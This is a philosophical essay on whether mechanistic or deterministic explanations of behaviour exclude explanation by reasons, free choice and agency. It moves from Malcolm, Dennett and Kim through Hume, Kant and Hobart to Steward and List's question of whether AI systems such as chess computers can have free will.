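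Malcolm denied that explanations by reasons could depend on more basic neural explanations. He contrasted them with a case where one law does depend on another. Going without food for a certain number of hours makes a creature hungry, and scientists discover that it does so only by way of a chemical condition of the tissues. The law about going without food then depends on the law about tissues. Malcolm thought the principle about wanting could not depend on a neural law in this way, because the meaning of "wants" makes it true. A complete neural theory could only show that the principle never applies to anybody, and Malcolm thought it would show this. If his argument works, nobody in a mechanistic world has any intentions, purposes or beliefs.

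Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's reconstruction makes a weak premise explicit, that if neural laws can't be more basic than principles about purposes, the two kinds of explanation can't both be true of the same behaviour. It isn't obvious why this follows. In noughts and crosses, a player who completes a line wins by definition, and no law of physics could be more basic than that, but a physicist could still explain how the pencil came to make the last cross.

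Malcolm's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the man would have climbed anyway. The philosopher Alvin Goldman granted that a desire causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it, leaving aside cases where two separate causes would each have been enough. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the desire unnecessary. Similarly, a closed circuit is sufficient to ring a doorbell, but the bell would not have rung if the visitor hadn't pressed the button, because the circuit would have stayed open. Malcolm's conclusion follows only if we imagine removing the man's desire while leaving his brain exactly as it was. If his brain would have had to be different for him to lack the desire, then without the desire he might well have stayed on the ground.

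The visitor presses the button before the circuit closes, whereas a desire may exist at the same time as the brain state that goes with it. Goldman's reply therefore needs some connection that stops the brain state from occurring without the desire. Malcolm considered three and rejected them all:

- The intention might simply be the brain state. Malcolm thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain, and hopeless to explain how having an intention and being in a neural condition could turn out to be the same property. But scientists didn't find out that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules by looking for the two in the same place. They accepted the identity because it explained so much.
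- The brain state might cause both the intention and the climbing, with the intention causing nothing. This is epiphenomenalism. Malcolm replied that the link between intending and doing would then be an accident, so there could be a world where everybody always did what they intended not to do. He called that a conceptual absurdity.
- The intention might be nothing more than the climbing and the behaviour that leads up to it. Malcolm replied that a man can intend to climb and then stop because it strikes him that he will look ridiculous. We can't describe all such obstacles without mentioning further beliefs and desires.

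Malcolm's point about meaning suggests a better connection. If intending to climb means, in part, being in a condition that leads to climbing unless something interferes, then a brain state with that effect is a good candidate for the intention, especially if seeing a hat on a roof tends to cause it. Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causes and effects, hold a view of this kind. This view rules out the absurd world, because a state that always led people to stay on the ground would not be an intention to climb.

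Functionalism also helps with Malcolm's most persuasive example, in which a hidden motor opens a door just as a man turns the knob. The man can still say that he turned the knob. If a second motor turned the knob, he can say that he moved his hand. But if the neural theory explains the movement of his hand, he seems to have nothing left to claim. The motors, however, would have run whatever the man wanted. Functionalists deny that this is true of his nerves, because his wanting to open the door is part of what is going on in them.

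### The calculator that had to answer 108

Dennett accepts that finding a mechanical cause for an action sometimes rules out explaining it by a reason. If a man seems to kick someone on purpose, but a doctor traces the kick to an epileptic discharge, we stop looking for a motive. But Dennett thinks such cases mislead us. We seldom attempt a physical explanation unless something has gone wrong, so we come to associate physical explanations with failures of reason.

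In Dennett's counterexample, a man asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. You do the sum on paper and say yes. He says he knows it should, but his wife designed it and she is no mathematician. You now have to study her blueprints without assuming that the design is good, since that is what he is asking about. If he has also dropped the calculator, you may have to check whether it still works as she intended. In both cases you stop assuming that the calculator is rational, but you don't assume that it is irrational. You may well find that it multiplies perfectly, and 108 is still the right answer even if the circuits make it inevitable.

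This seems correct, but Malcolm could accept it. He complained that the man's purpose would have no effect on his movements, and a calculator can give right answers without having a purpose. The example shows that a mechanical explanation leaves open whether a response is rational. Dennett needs a further argument to show that a response can happen *because* there was a good reason for it, and he gives one in his reply to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

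MacIntyre called behaviour rational if some logically relevant consideration can influence or inhibit it. He reasoned that if giving a man a new argument is necessary and sufficient to change his mind, then nothing else can be sufficient, so neither glands nor any other prior cause can determine rational behaviour. Dennett replied that presenting an argument is itself a physical event, which moves air, vibrates eardrums and has further effects deep in the listener's brain. It won't change the path of a cannonball, but human perceptual systems respond to such events. So even if a man's behaviour had causes, we might still have been able to argue him out of it, because arguing with him would have changed the causes.

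Words can also affect people without giving them a reason. If somebody creeps up behind you and yells "flinch, please!", you will flinch, but you won't be complying with the request. Any other loud noise would presumably have the same effect. Dennett calls this a short circuit, and contrasts it with input that affects someone through the information it carries.

The same contrast answers another of Malcolm's examples, in which a boy runs after a ball he has failed to catch. Malcolm supposes that a neurological technician can explain every movement of the boy's limbs "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball", or can even control his movements by altering his nervous system. After enough demonstrations, Malcolm thinks, we would stop believing that people run after things because they want them. But explaining the boy's movements is different from controlling them. While the technician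 is in control, the boy may run the same way wherever the ball goes. When nobody interferes, light from the ball reaches his eyes and changes his brain, so if the ball bounces to the left, he turns left. The technician can describe the boy's brain at one moment without mentioning the ball, but can't explain how it came to be in that state without mentioning it.

Dennett finds some truth in MacIntyre's suspicion that mechanisms are too rigid to be rational. A *Sphex* wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the edge and goes in to check again. One wasp did this forty times. We could imagine redesigning the wasp to cope with this trick and then the next, but some other trick would always defeat her. Dennett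 concludes that every finite mechanism, including a person, is rigid in this way somewhere. This means only that people are imperfectly rational, which we already knew. If a physiologist needed twenty detailed volumes to explain how a man's behaviour is controlled, we would have no reason to call his behaviour "merely" mechanical, as we do the wasp's.

Strander points out in *Tropism and Equivocation* that this part of Dennett's reply changes MacIntyre's definition. MacIntyre asked whether *some* relevant consideration could affect the behaviour, but the argument from the wasp assumes that behaviour is rational only if *every* relevant consideration would affect it. Nobody is rational in the second sense, so Dennett's point about imperfect rationality refutes a stronger claim than MacIntyre made. Dennett's better answer to MacIntyre is that arguments are among the physical causes of what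 people do.

Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, accepts that Dennett has reconciled mechanism with one kind of explanation by reasons, but thinks it is the wrong kind. He reads Dennett as treating rationality as a matter of good design. He argues that when we praise or blame people, we use a richer "folk stance" and want the responsibility to stop with them, not with events before they acted. This may be true of blame, but the man's wish for his hat could help to explain his climbing even if he didn't meet this further condition for deserving blame.

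### What does the desire add?

Goldman's reply leaves open a harder question, whether the desire itself helps cause the action. Suppose that if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would have been different, so he would not have climbed. His brain state might still move his legs without the desire contributing anything.

*Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* argues that this question doesn't arise, because neural causes explain movements while intentions explain actions, which belong to a different level. On its account, a sufficient neural cause excludes only *competing* causes, which are events we could intelligibly think had produced the movement instead. An intention isn't a competitor, because it has a content that a person can understand and act on, and a muscle can't understand anything. The paper also accepts that if the man had not wanted his hat, some of the events in his brain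 would not have happened. But if an intention as such can't move a muscle, and the man gets onto the roof only because his muscles move, it isn't clear how his intention helps him get there.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this difficulty precise in his exclusion argument, which is probably the strongest modern form of Malcolm's. In outline:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
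2. A desire is not identical with any physical state, even if it depends on one.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim at once.
4. Ordinary actions are not cases of overdetermination.
5. So a desire causes no physical events, including the movements of a person's body.

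Unlike Malcolm, Kim doesn't need to assume that the man would have climbed without the desire. He can accept everything Goldman says and still ask what the desire adds. If Kim's argument works, it shows that a desire either is something physical or has no physical effects. If the man's desire is physical, it helps to get him up the ladder because it is one of the neural causes, so the argument doesn't show that reasons have no effects. Kim aimed it at philosophers who accept both premise 1 and premise 2. For beliefs and desires, he preferred to give up premise 2, because he thought they reduce to the physical states that play the right causal role.

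Many philosophers resist that identity, because people with different brains can want the same thing. They can instead reject premise 3 by using an account of causation like the one developed by James Woodward and others, on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. Suppose that any of a thousand slightly different brain states would count as the man's wanting his hat, and that he is in number 417. He still climbs if we nudge him into number 418, but he stays on the ground if we tell him that the hat on the roof is his neighbour's. So wanting the hat is a better candidate for the cause of his climbing than his exact brain state, although that state may explain which foot he put on the ladder first. This resembles Dennett's point about the broker, whose order for 500 shares could have reached the market through many different movements.

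Sometimes the same test favours the physical cause. If a lesion stops a man from saying "father", he can't say it whether he loves his father or has a bet to win, but he could if the lesion were repaired. This is why discovering a lesion displaces both the psychoanalyst's explanation and the layman's, while a complete theory of a healthy brain need not displace any explanation.

Kim would not have been satisfied, because he thought of causation as one event producing another. A gardener who forgets to water the plants makes a difference to whether they live, but it's odd to say that anything the gardener did produced their deaths. Perhaps production is what physics ultimately describes. But if we count only production at the most fundamental level, it is hard to see how neurons cause anything either. (Kim denied that his argument led this far, since he thought a whole can have causal powers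 its parts lack.) For the question about reasons, making a difference seems to be enough, because someone who shouts up that the hat belongs to the neighbour wants to know whether that will bring the man down.

### Can anyone assert mechanism?

Malcolm argued that if mechanism rules out intentions, nobody can state that mechanism is true, because to state something is to utter a sentence intentionally. He compared the mechanist with a man who says that he is unconscious. The man can't say this of himself without absurdity, but somebody else can say it of him, whereas nobody can consistently assert mechanism. A speaker could avoid the inconsistency only by holding that mechanism is true of everyone else, which leads to a form of solipsism. On Malcolm's view, mechanists could have no rational grounds for their position either. He suggested that they adopt the motto "One cannot speak, therefore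 one must be silent." Dennett remarks that Malcolm "dropped the ball on the goal line" with this motto, since it is hard to see how a mechanist without intentions could follow a motto or endorse its "therefore".

Malcolm knew that this would not prove mechanism false. The universe might have contained only organisms whose movements a neural theory completely explained, and nobody who could assert that theory. At most, his argument would show that no one can consistently assert mechanism or have grounds for it. Even this depends on the first half of his argument, because if a man can want his hat while his nerves cause him to climb, he can also mean what he says while his nerves cause him to speak.

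Dennett concludes from the paradox only that anyone who holds views must take the intentional stance at least towards themselves. He later drew the same lesson about the Martians. He doesn't infer that mechanism fails to apply to human beings, or even that there will always be people to take the stance, since we might all be turned into zombies next week.

### From Epicurus to Anscombe

The charge that determinism defeats itself is much older than neurophysiology. Epicurus held that someone who says that everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because he must admit that the denial happens by necessity too. If this works, the determinist can't complain that his opponent was free to know better. He can still say that his opponent is wrong, just as a stopped clock can be wrong even though it couldn't show any other time.

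C. S. Lewis made a stronger charge in *Miracles* (1947). His target was naturalism, the view that nothing exists outside nature, but the reasoning applies equally to determinism. We distrust a belief once we learn that it has an irrational cause, as when a man thinks that all dogs are dangerous because a dog frightened him as a child. If naturalism is true, Lewis argued, all our thoughts have irrational causes, so we should distrust all of them, including the thought that naturalism is true.

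The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe replied to Lewis the following year. She distinguished irrational causes, such as prejudice or delirium, from non-rational ones, such as events in the brain. We distrust beliefs that come from prejudice because we have found that prejudice often leads people into error. We could not find the same about brain events in general, because people who reason well have them too. Anscombe also separated the cause of a belief from its ground. We find out whether a proof is valid by examining it, and how someone came to offer it can't make a valid proof invalid. Lewis later rewrote the chapter.

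*How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself* (Knaster, 1986) quotes a 1972 version of the argument by A. Aaron Snyder that seems to blur this distinction. Snyder wrote that physically sufficient causes "would leave no room for the conceptual sufficiency of reasons". But "sufficient" has two senses. The premises of a proof are sufficient for its conclusion if they can't be true while the conclusion is false, whereas a brain state is sufficient for a belief if anyone in that state will hold the belief. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic make 108 the right answer and the circuits make the calculator display it, and neither excludes the other.

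Lewis can still ask whether anyone ever believes a conclusion because of its grounds if brain events are enough to produce the belief. This is Malcolm's question applied to beliefs.

### Some causes track the evidence

James Jordan made this the centre of his argument in 1969. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972) report in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* that he allowed that a rational judgement may have necessary causes but denied that it can have sufficient ones. He argued that if determinism is true, earlier causes settle both what each of us believes and what each of us counts as good evidence or a valid inference. Nothing ensures that these causes agree with the real standards of good reasoning, so our beliefs would be true only by luck, and we couldn't find out if they were false. If the argument works, it shows that nobody in a determined world could know determinism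 to be true. Determinism might still be true, but we would know very little.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had already pointed out that a calculating machine's operations have causes and also follow the laws of logic. Jordan replied that people build these machines to follow those laws, and that nothing similar guarantees that human reasoning follows them. Adolf Grünbaum, another defender of determinism, thought that people who argue as Jordan did confuse causing a belief with forcing it on someone. In his view, the decisive cause of a person's belief may be their awareness of the evidence. True and false beliefs all have causes, and a belief is warranted if it has the right kind of cause.

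Suppose two calculators both show 108 when someone enters 18 × 6. One works, and the other has a display stuck at 108. Both answers are correct, and physical causes fully determine both. But if someone enters 18 × 7, the working calculator shows 126 and the other still shows 108. Only the working calculator has the right kind of causal history, in which the answer depends on the numbers entered in the way multiplication requires.

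People differ in the same way. A father and a judge at a piano competition both conclude that the father's daughter played best. The judge sat behind a screen and did not know who was playing. If the daughter had played badly, the judge would have given the prize to someone else, but the father would still have thought she deserved it. Both beliefs may have a complete neural explanation, and the father may even be right. But if we learnt that he would have believed it however she played, we would stop counting his opinion as evidence of how she played. His bias is the kind of cause that Lewis had in mind. It is a mistake to treat the judge's brain as another bias, because the judge's belief depended on how she played.

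Determinism leaves open whether we are more like the judge or the father, and Jordan could fairly ask how we would ever know. But his claim that determined beings can't recognise their own mistakes is too strong. A calculator could check each multiplication by dividing the product by one of the numbers entered, and show an error message if the result wasn't the other number. People check one another's sums, and they put judges behind screens because they know about bias. Each check has causes too, but it can still catch an error if it fails in different circumstances from the process it checks.

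Someone may ask why any of our checks should be reliable, if nobody designed us as we design calculators. Boyle and colleagues suggest that a determinist could appeal to the survival value of getting things right. This is only a partial answer, because an animal that runs from every rustle in the grass may live long and be mistaken most of the time. But the problem isn't special to determinism, since we would still need some reason to think that our beliefs followed the evidence if they had no sufficient causes. Grünbaum goes too far when he claims that only determinism gives us a basis for trusting our judgements, because a thermometer that misreads by pure chance once in a thousand times is still a good guide to the temperature.

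To test what happens when a belief has a thoroughly bad cause, Dennett describes a man called Tom, whom a surgeon or brainwasher has given the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone at a party asks Tom whether he is an only child, he mentions the brother, but he is baffled when asked for the brother's name. He can't recall a face or any memories of a brother, remembers growing up as an only child, and loses the belief. The belief would last longer if the surgeon had also supplied a name and childhood memories and removed the real ones. In another version, Tom insists both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother, and we conclude that the operation has damaged his ability to reason.

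Dennett infers that nobody can simply implant a belief, because a belief is something a person has endorsed based on how it fits with their other beliefs. This seems a little strong, since Tom apparently did believe he had a brother until somebody asked for the brother's name. But the stories show that the first cause of a belief matters less than whether the belief holds up under questioning. If Tom later found a birth certificate and met the brother, he would have good grounds for a belief that the surgeon had put there.

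### Does the determinist's "ought" require free choice?

Boyle and colleagues agree that Jordan begged the question, because he assumed that good reasons can't be among the causes of a belief. They offer an argument that is meant to avoid this. By determinism they mean any theory on which we are always mistaken to think that we freely choose between open alternatives, so theories with random gaps count as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

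1. Determinists don't observe that determinism is true. They offer it as a simpler explanation of human action than one that includes free choice.
2. They therefore rely on a rule that one *ought not* to add needless complications to an explanation. That rule in turn depends on a more general one, that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends.
3. People can follow such a rule or ignore it. It differs from a law of logic, since nobody who understands "both P and not P" can accept it as coherent.
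4. Something must account for whether a person follows the rule, and if prior causes did so, the rule would lose its force. Prior causes would account equally well for the determinist's "ought" and for the opponent's.
5. So what accounts for it is free choice, and determinists imply that free choice is possible whenever they argue for their view.

The authors do not claim that anyone has ever chosen freely or ever will. They use the example of a sleeper to explain the difference between being able to choose freely and actually doing so. If someone asks "Are you awake, dear?" and hears "No", the person may be talking in their sleep, so the answer proves nothing. But if the question is "Can you respond?", "No" refutes itself, because even a sleeper who says it has responded. Similarly, they argue, a determinist who appeals to the rule shows only that someone *can* choose freely. If they are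 right, determinism in their sense is false, which is more than Malcolm or Jordan claimed to show.

The doubtful step is the fourth, which says that a determinist could exclude the opposing view only by preventing anyone from putting it forward, since both views have causes. This confuses an explanation of why someone says "ought" with an account of what makes one hypothesis better than another. Suppose two navigators give different positions for a ship, and prior causes fully explain both answers. One position can still match the coastline better than the other. The captain can exclude the worse one by looking at the coast, without silencing the navigator who gave it.

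A rule also keeps its force when something causes people to keep to it. Perhaps a rule has a point only if people sometimes break it, but that doesn't mean a person who keeps to it today could have broken it in exactly the same circumstances. The authors might reply that a person, unlike a calculator, can understand a rule and follow it because they understand it. That is true, but the determinist can count this understanding among the causes. Ruling that out requires assuming that causes and norms compete, which is very close to the assumption the authors criticise in Jordan.

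### Must a justified believer be able to believe otherwise?

The version that holds up best, which the philosopher Robert Lockie has defended at length, is about intellectual duty. On his view, having a justified belief means having met one's intellectual obligations, such as weighing the evidence fairly and looking for more when it is thin. If "ought" implies "can", people have such obligations only if they can think and inquire in more than one way. Lockie argues that determinism would take away that ability, and the obligations with it. Nobody would then be justified in believing anything, including determinism.

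Lockie's argument would establish that if determinism is true, nobody has lived up to an intellectual duty in accepting it. It would not show that determinism is false, or justify anyone in denying it. Nor does it depend on our beliefs failing to fit the evidence. A determined reasoner might be as reliable as the best calculator and still not be justified in Lockie's sense.

Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu answer that "ought implies can" is too weak to give this result. Suppose a woman ought to believe that a bridge is unsafe, because she has read the engineer's report, and she does believe it. The principle requires that she be able to believe this, and she is, since she does. To conclude that determinism removes her obligation, we need the further principle that she must also be able *not* to believe it, which Elzein and Pernu find much less plausible. Now suppose her brother has read the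 same report, but prior causes lead him to ignore it. If he couldn't have believed that the bridge was unsafe, then by "ought implies can" he had no obligation to believe it. So the argument may prevent determinists from accusing careless people of breaking a duty, as Epicurus suspected, while leaving careful people's beliefs justified.

Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette considers a related charge, that denying free will is self-defeating. A proposition doesn't defeat itself just because someone can't reasonably believe it, he argues, and believing it might be self-defeating on some grounds and not on others. He thinks the charge fails, but warns free will sceptics that they should either accept that people are sometimes able to do otherwise or reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the principle is true, a sceptic who denies that anyone could ever do otherwise can't consistently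 tell opponents that they ought to have believed something else.

An everyday example also gives us reason to doubt that justification requires the power to believe otherwise. A woman who sees heavy rain through the window can't make herself believe that it is dry, yet few beliefs are better justified than hers. Lockie's defenders can reply that the duty applies to inquiry, not to belief itself, since she could have stayed away from the window. But it is hard to see why she would know any less about the weather if something had made it certain that she would look.

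## Can someone be predicted and still be the one who acts?

If a woman's husband is certain that she will check the weather before she goes out, nobody concludes that she doesn't really check it. Hume, Kant and Mill all thought that something similar is true of everything people do, no matter how accurately it can be predicted. But Kant had only contempt for the kind of explanation Hume gave.

### The gaoler and the walls

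Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, pointed out that we constantly rely on predictions of how other people will act. A poor craftsman who works alone still takes his goods to market expecting to find buyers, and a manufacturer counts on his workers as much as on his tools. Hume also describes a prisoner with no money or influence, who considers the gaoler's character and decides that he has a better chance of breaking through the walls and bars than of persuading the gaoler to free him. When the prisoner is led to the scaffold, he is as sure that the guards will stay loyal as he is that the axe will kill him.

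Hume thought that "necessity" meant only that similar events regularly go together and that we infer one from the other. In that sense, everyone already believes that human actions are necessary. By "liberty" he meant the power to act or not act according to what we will. Everyone who isn't "a prisoner and in chains" has this power. The two are compatible, so he thought the dispute was only about words.

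The prisoner's lack of money matters more than Hume acknowledges. If he had some, he would probably try bribing the gaoler first, because what the gaoler does, unlike what a wall does, depends on what people offer him and what he thinks of the offer. Hume uses the example to show that we predict people and walls by the same sort of inference, but it also shows that people can be predictable because they respond to reasons.

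Mill, in *A System of Logic*, held that if we knew someone's character and all the motives acting on them, we could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. He added that we don't feel less free when our close friends are sure what we will do, and that we may even resent their doubts. Hobart's *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934) gives an example. You are alone in a room with £1,000 of somebody else's money, and nobody would know if you took it. You would have reason to feel insulted if I said that you are a free being and I have no idea what you will do, but not if I said that you certainly won't take it.

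Some predictions annoy people, such as "I knew you were going to say that". Hobart thinks this is because people know so little about one another that a remark they can predict must come from a fairly simple mind. On this view, people dislike being *easy* to predict, and would have no reason to mind if a being who knew everything about them could predict them. This seems right, and it may account for much of the appeal of the argument from predictability. But feeling free is weak evidence of being free, so Mill's observation shows only that a friend's confidence in predicting someone is no evidence that the person isn't free.

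Kant also accepted the prediction. He wrote in *The Critique of Practical Reason* that if we had enough insight into a man's motives and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. But he rejected the idea that an action is free merely because its causes lie inside the agent. By that standard, a clock is free because it moves its own hands. Kant called this reply a "wretched subterfuge" that offered only "the freedom of a turnspit", a device for roasting meat that keeps turning once somebody has wound it up. He thought it made no difference whether the inner causes were thoughts or springs, because the past produced the thoughts too, and the past is no longer in anyone's power.

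Kant's own solution was that causal necessity applies only to things as they appear to us in time. As a thing in itself, a person is outside time, and the whole series of their actions depends on a character they give themselves. Kant admitted that this was hard to explain clearly. It is also hard to see how a self outside time could change its mind, since that seems to require a before and an after. His theory is therefore of limited use for reconciling prediction with agency, because he concedes that we could not be free if time belonged to things in themselves.

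### An act from nowhere

Hobart, whose real name was Dickinson Miller, thought that the freedom Kant's clock lacks would be of no use to anybody. If an act doesn't come from anything a person is, wants or cares about, it is as if his legs suddenly carried him somewhere he didn't want to go, or a "freakish demon" put the decision into his head. We couldn't praise him for it, since praise describes what someone is like. Hume had argued similarly that if actions weren't caused by character, a man would be as innocent after a horrible crime as on the day he was born.

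Hobart thought people resist this because they can't recognise a familiar thing once someone has divided it into parts. He retells a story about a German pastor who explained to his villagers how a steam locomotive worked. They nodded eagerly, then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. Supposing that a self stands apart from a person's character and does the real deciding repeats the villagers' mistake. We would still have to ask how that self decides, and whether it does so because of what it prefers.

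Hobart's argument is strong against a choice with no connection to character, but an undetermined choice can still have that connection. Suppose a woman's honesty makes it 95% likely that she will leave the £1,000 on the table, and chance accounts for the rest. If she leaves it, her honesty still explains why. Hobart says only that an act fails to be the agent's *in so far as* it is undetermined, so he has shown at most that chance adds nothing to agency, not that agency requires determinism, despite his title.

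Hobart, like many compatibilists, takes "could have done otherwise" to mean "would have, if she had preferred to". This reading has a different weakness. A woman might be so afraid of dogs that she can't bring herself to want to stroke one. She would stroke the dog if she preferred to, yet it seems wrong to say that she can. Hobart makes an exception for "certain morbid states" but doesn't explain how her inability to want something differs from anyone else's. He can't say the difference is that her wants have causes, because on his view everybody's do. A better answer is that most people who don't want to stroke a dog would want to if they had a good enough reason, such as reassuring a child, but no reason would make her want to.

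### Four forecasts about £1,000

This answer suggests a way to tell which predictions are a threat. Suppose four people correctly predict that the woman will leave the money where it is. Her friend knows she is honest. A neurologist has worked out what her nerve cells will do. An insurer knows only her age and postcode, and that 97% of similar people leave such money alone. The fourth has secretly given her a drug that will paralyse her arms.

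Only the friend mentions her reasons. But suppose she learns, just before she enters the room, that the money is hers. The friend would change his forecast if he heard the news, and the neurologist would change it too, because the measurements would now show a different brain state. The insurer and the fourth person would both keep their forecasts, but only the fourth person's would be right, because the drug works whatever she wants.

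So a forecast can leave out someone's reasons even though those reasons produce the act. The neurologist is in the same position as Dennett's Martians. The insurer relies on a pattern that exists largely because most people in his tables had reasons like hers. A forecast should worry us if it both ignores her reasons and would stay correct if they changed. That is a sign of bypassing, in which the causes of her behaviour don't work through her beliefs and desires.

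Bypassing can be partial. If we found that many people vote for whichever candidate is at the top of the ballot paper, even when the order of the names changes, we would have grounds to doubt the reasons they gave for their votes. Their opinions of the candidates would have mattered less than they believed, whether or not anyone had predicted how they would vote.

Fatalism in effect claims that bypassing is universal. The physicist Arthur Eddington asked how his struggle to give up smoking could matter if the laws of physics already determined that he would have a pipe between his lips the next day. Hobart replied that they determine this only if he gives up the struggle, because the struggle is one of the causes of what he does. Mill compared death from lack of air, which nothing can prevent, with death from poison, which an antidote can sometimes prevent. Both deaths have causes, but only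 the first is necessary in the sense that frightens people, and he thought human actions were nearly always like the second.

Even a prediction based on someone's reasons can be unwelcome if somebody else instilled those reasons. An advertiser may correctly expect you to buy a watch because you want one, having spent a year making you want it. Mill's opponents, followers of the social reformer Robert Owen, argued that everyone is in this position, since circumstances form our characters. Mill answered that a person's own wish to change is one of those circumstances. He granted that the wish has a cause too, usually our experience of the harm our character has done us. This explains how people can change in a determined world, but Kant would have said that a person who changes this way is still like the turnspit, only more complicated.

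### Steward and the open future

The philosopher Helen Steward develops a stronger version of Kant's complaint in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), without his timeless self. Most incompatibilists say that determinism would rule out free will or moral responsibility. Steward says that it would rule out action of any kind, including a cat's decision to jump off a wall. Her argument is roughly this:

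1. To act is to settle something at the time of acting, such as whether one's arm goes up and when.
2. A creature can settle something only if it wasn't already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature settled everything long ago.
4. So if determinism is true, no creature ever acts.

Steward is confident that people and many other animals do act, so she concludes that determinism is false. On her view, indeterminism leaves something for the animal to settle, rather than leaving the action to chance. If a man has every reason to accept a job and none to refuse it, his acceptance can still be an action even if he couldn't have refused for no reason, as long as he could have refrained from accepting at that moment.

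Her argument deals well with Hobart's demon, because the alternative to acting is usually just not acting yet, and there is little mystery in how someone who reaches for a pen might have reached for it a second later. It also fits our ordinary view that a stone will roll until something stops it, but that it is partly up to a cat whether it stays on a wall.

The argument is about determinism rather than prediction. If a man accepts nine job offers out of ten on the day they arrive, his wife may safely predict that he will accept this one, and he can still settle the matter in Steward's sense. Steward requires only that the complete facts and laws do not fix what he will do. Anyone who uses her argument against Mill's example of friends who confidently predict what we will do has therefore confused prediction in practice with determinism.

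The weak point in Steward's argument is the word "settle". When a committee splits evenly, the chair's casting vote settles whether the motion passes, in the sense that the motion would have failed if she had voted the other way. That remains true even if the state of the world in 1900 entailed her vote. Steward needs a stronger sense, in which settling something means closing off what the whole past had left open, and she thinks this is part of our concept of action. But if physicists announced tomorrow that the world was deterministic, it seems more natural to say that people had been opening doors and casting votes all along than that nobody had ever done either. Steward can reply that we are surer that there are agents than of any such announcement. That is a fair reason to give up determinism rather than agency, but only if we already agree that we can't keep both.

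Panagiotou (2020), in *A rationalist argument for libertarian free will*, argues that thought requires alternatives, as action is said to. On this view, knowledge depends on being answerable to reasons, and a person is answerable to reasons only if they can either meet or violate what those reasons require. Panagiotou openly assumes that "ought" implies "can" and that reasons can't be reduced to anything else. Elzein and Pernu's reply to Lockie, that "ought implies can" doesn't require the power to do the opposite, also applies here.

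### Tea, coffee and two levels

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, tries to show that an agent can have the open alternatives incompatibilists require even if physics is deterministic. He holds that a system with free will must be an intentional agent, must sometimes have alternative courses of action, and must have intentional states that make the difference to what it does. He argues that whether the system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it.

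In a toy model of how this could work, a man in a café can be in any of four brain states, and each state leads by physical law to exactly one act.

| Brain state | His state of mind | What he orders |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Torn between tea and coffee | Tea |
| p₂ | Torn between tea and coffee | Coffee |
| p₃ | Set on tea | Tea |
| p₄ | Set on tea | Tea |

Let f(p) be the act that follows brain state p. The acts open to someone in state of mind m are the values of f(p) for all the brain states p that realise m. If he is torn between tea and coffee, he could order either, but if he is set on tea, he could order only tea. Physics is deterministic in this world, but psychology isn't, because two brain states that realise the same state of mind can lead him to order different drinks.

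In one respect, this openness is a fact about how the two levels fit together, not just our ignorance of which brain state he is in. Laplace's intelligence would know that he is in p₁ and will order tea, but whatever anyone knew, being torn would still sometimes be followed by tea and sometimes by coffee. His beliefs and desires don't settle which, and the model contains no more information about them.

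But facts of this kind are very common. The description "someone threw the die from a cup" leaves six results open, even if the die's exact position and speed fix the result, and nobody thinks the die has a choice. List would agree, since a die isn't an intentional agent and so fails his first condition. It is harder to say whether this kind of openness gives an *agent* anything worth having. Whether the man orders tea or coffee depends on whether he is in p₁ or p₂, and by construction he wants and thinks the same things in both. Hobart would say that the choice is no more the man's own than if a demon had made it for him, even though the difference that settles it is in his brain.

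List's third condition makes this difficulty worse. He counts a state of mind as the difference-making cause of an act only if the person wouldn't have acted that way without it and would act the same way if he had it in similar circumstances. Being torn fails the second test, since in p₂ it leads to coffee. We can repair the model by adding a step in which the man forms an intention, and the intention to order tea always leads to tea. His intention then controls his order. But which intention he forms still depends on p₁ or p₂, so he has control only after the point where he has alternatives.

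The model also has trouble with predictable choices. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he insists that the choice is his and that he could choose otherwise. If 99 out of 100 equally likely brain states that realise his tastes lead to a soft drink and one leads to wine, his friends will be right 99% of the time and both drinks will be open to him. If all 100 lead to a soft drink, the model gives him no alternative. The same problem arises with Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther had a real choice, because he could have recanted by abandoning his values. This seems sensible, but it treats an option as something the agent could consider and reject, whereas the toy model counts only acts that some realisation of the agent's actual state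 of mind would produce.

List's other argument for alternatives fits Luther better. When economists or political scientists explain a choice, they list the options, suppose that the person compares them, and explain why the person chose one over the others. The explanation makes no sense unless the rejected options were really options. But compatibilists like Hobart always accepted that people have options in this sense. An incompatibilist such as van Inwagen asks whether the man could have ordered coffee given the *whole* past, including p₁, and the answer is still no. Elzein and Pernu, who have also criticised List's theory, conclude that it does not resolve the old deadlock. I think they are right, though the toy model does refute the view that determinism in physics automatically makes psychology deterministic.

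### Would a chess computer have a choice?

List applies his three conditions to artificial systems. His test is whether treating a system as an agent that chooses explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. It doesn't matter to him that the system runs on deterministic algorithms, or whether anyone can predict it. He thinks thermostats and simple chess computers fail this test, so he denies that they have free will. We can describe a chess computer as a device that turns each position on the board into exactly one next position, without mentioning choice, and he thinks this description explains its play equally well.

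That conclusion seems premature. The rule that turns one position into the next is "make the move with the highest value", and List admits in a footnote that someone might say we haven't eliminated the choice if we need the computer's goals to state the rule. Without the goals, we would need a table of positions and moves far too large to write down. Dennett, who recommended predicting such computers by asking what a good move would be, would presumably have said that the goals are a real part of the explanation.

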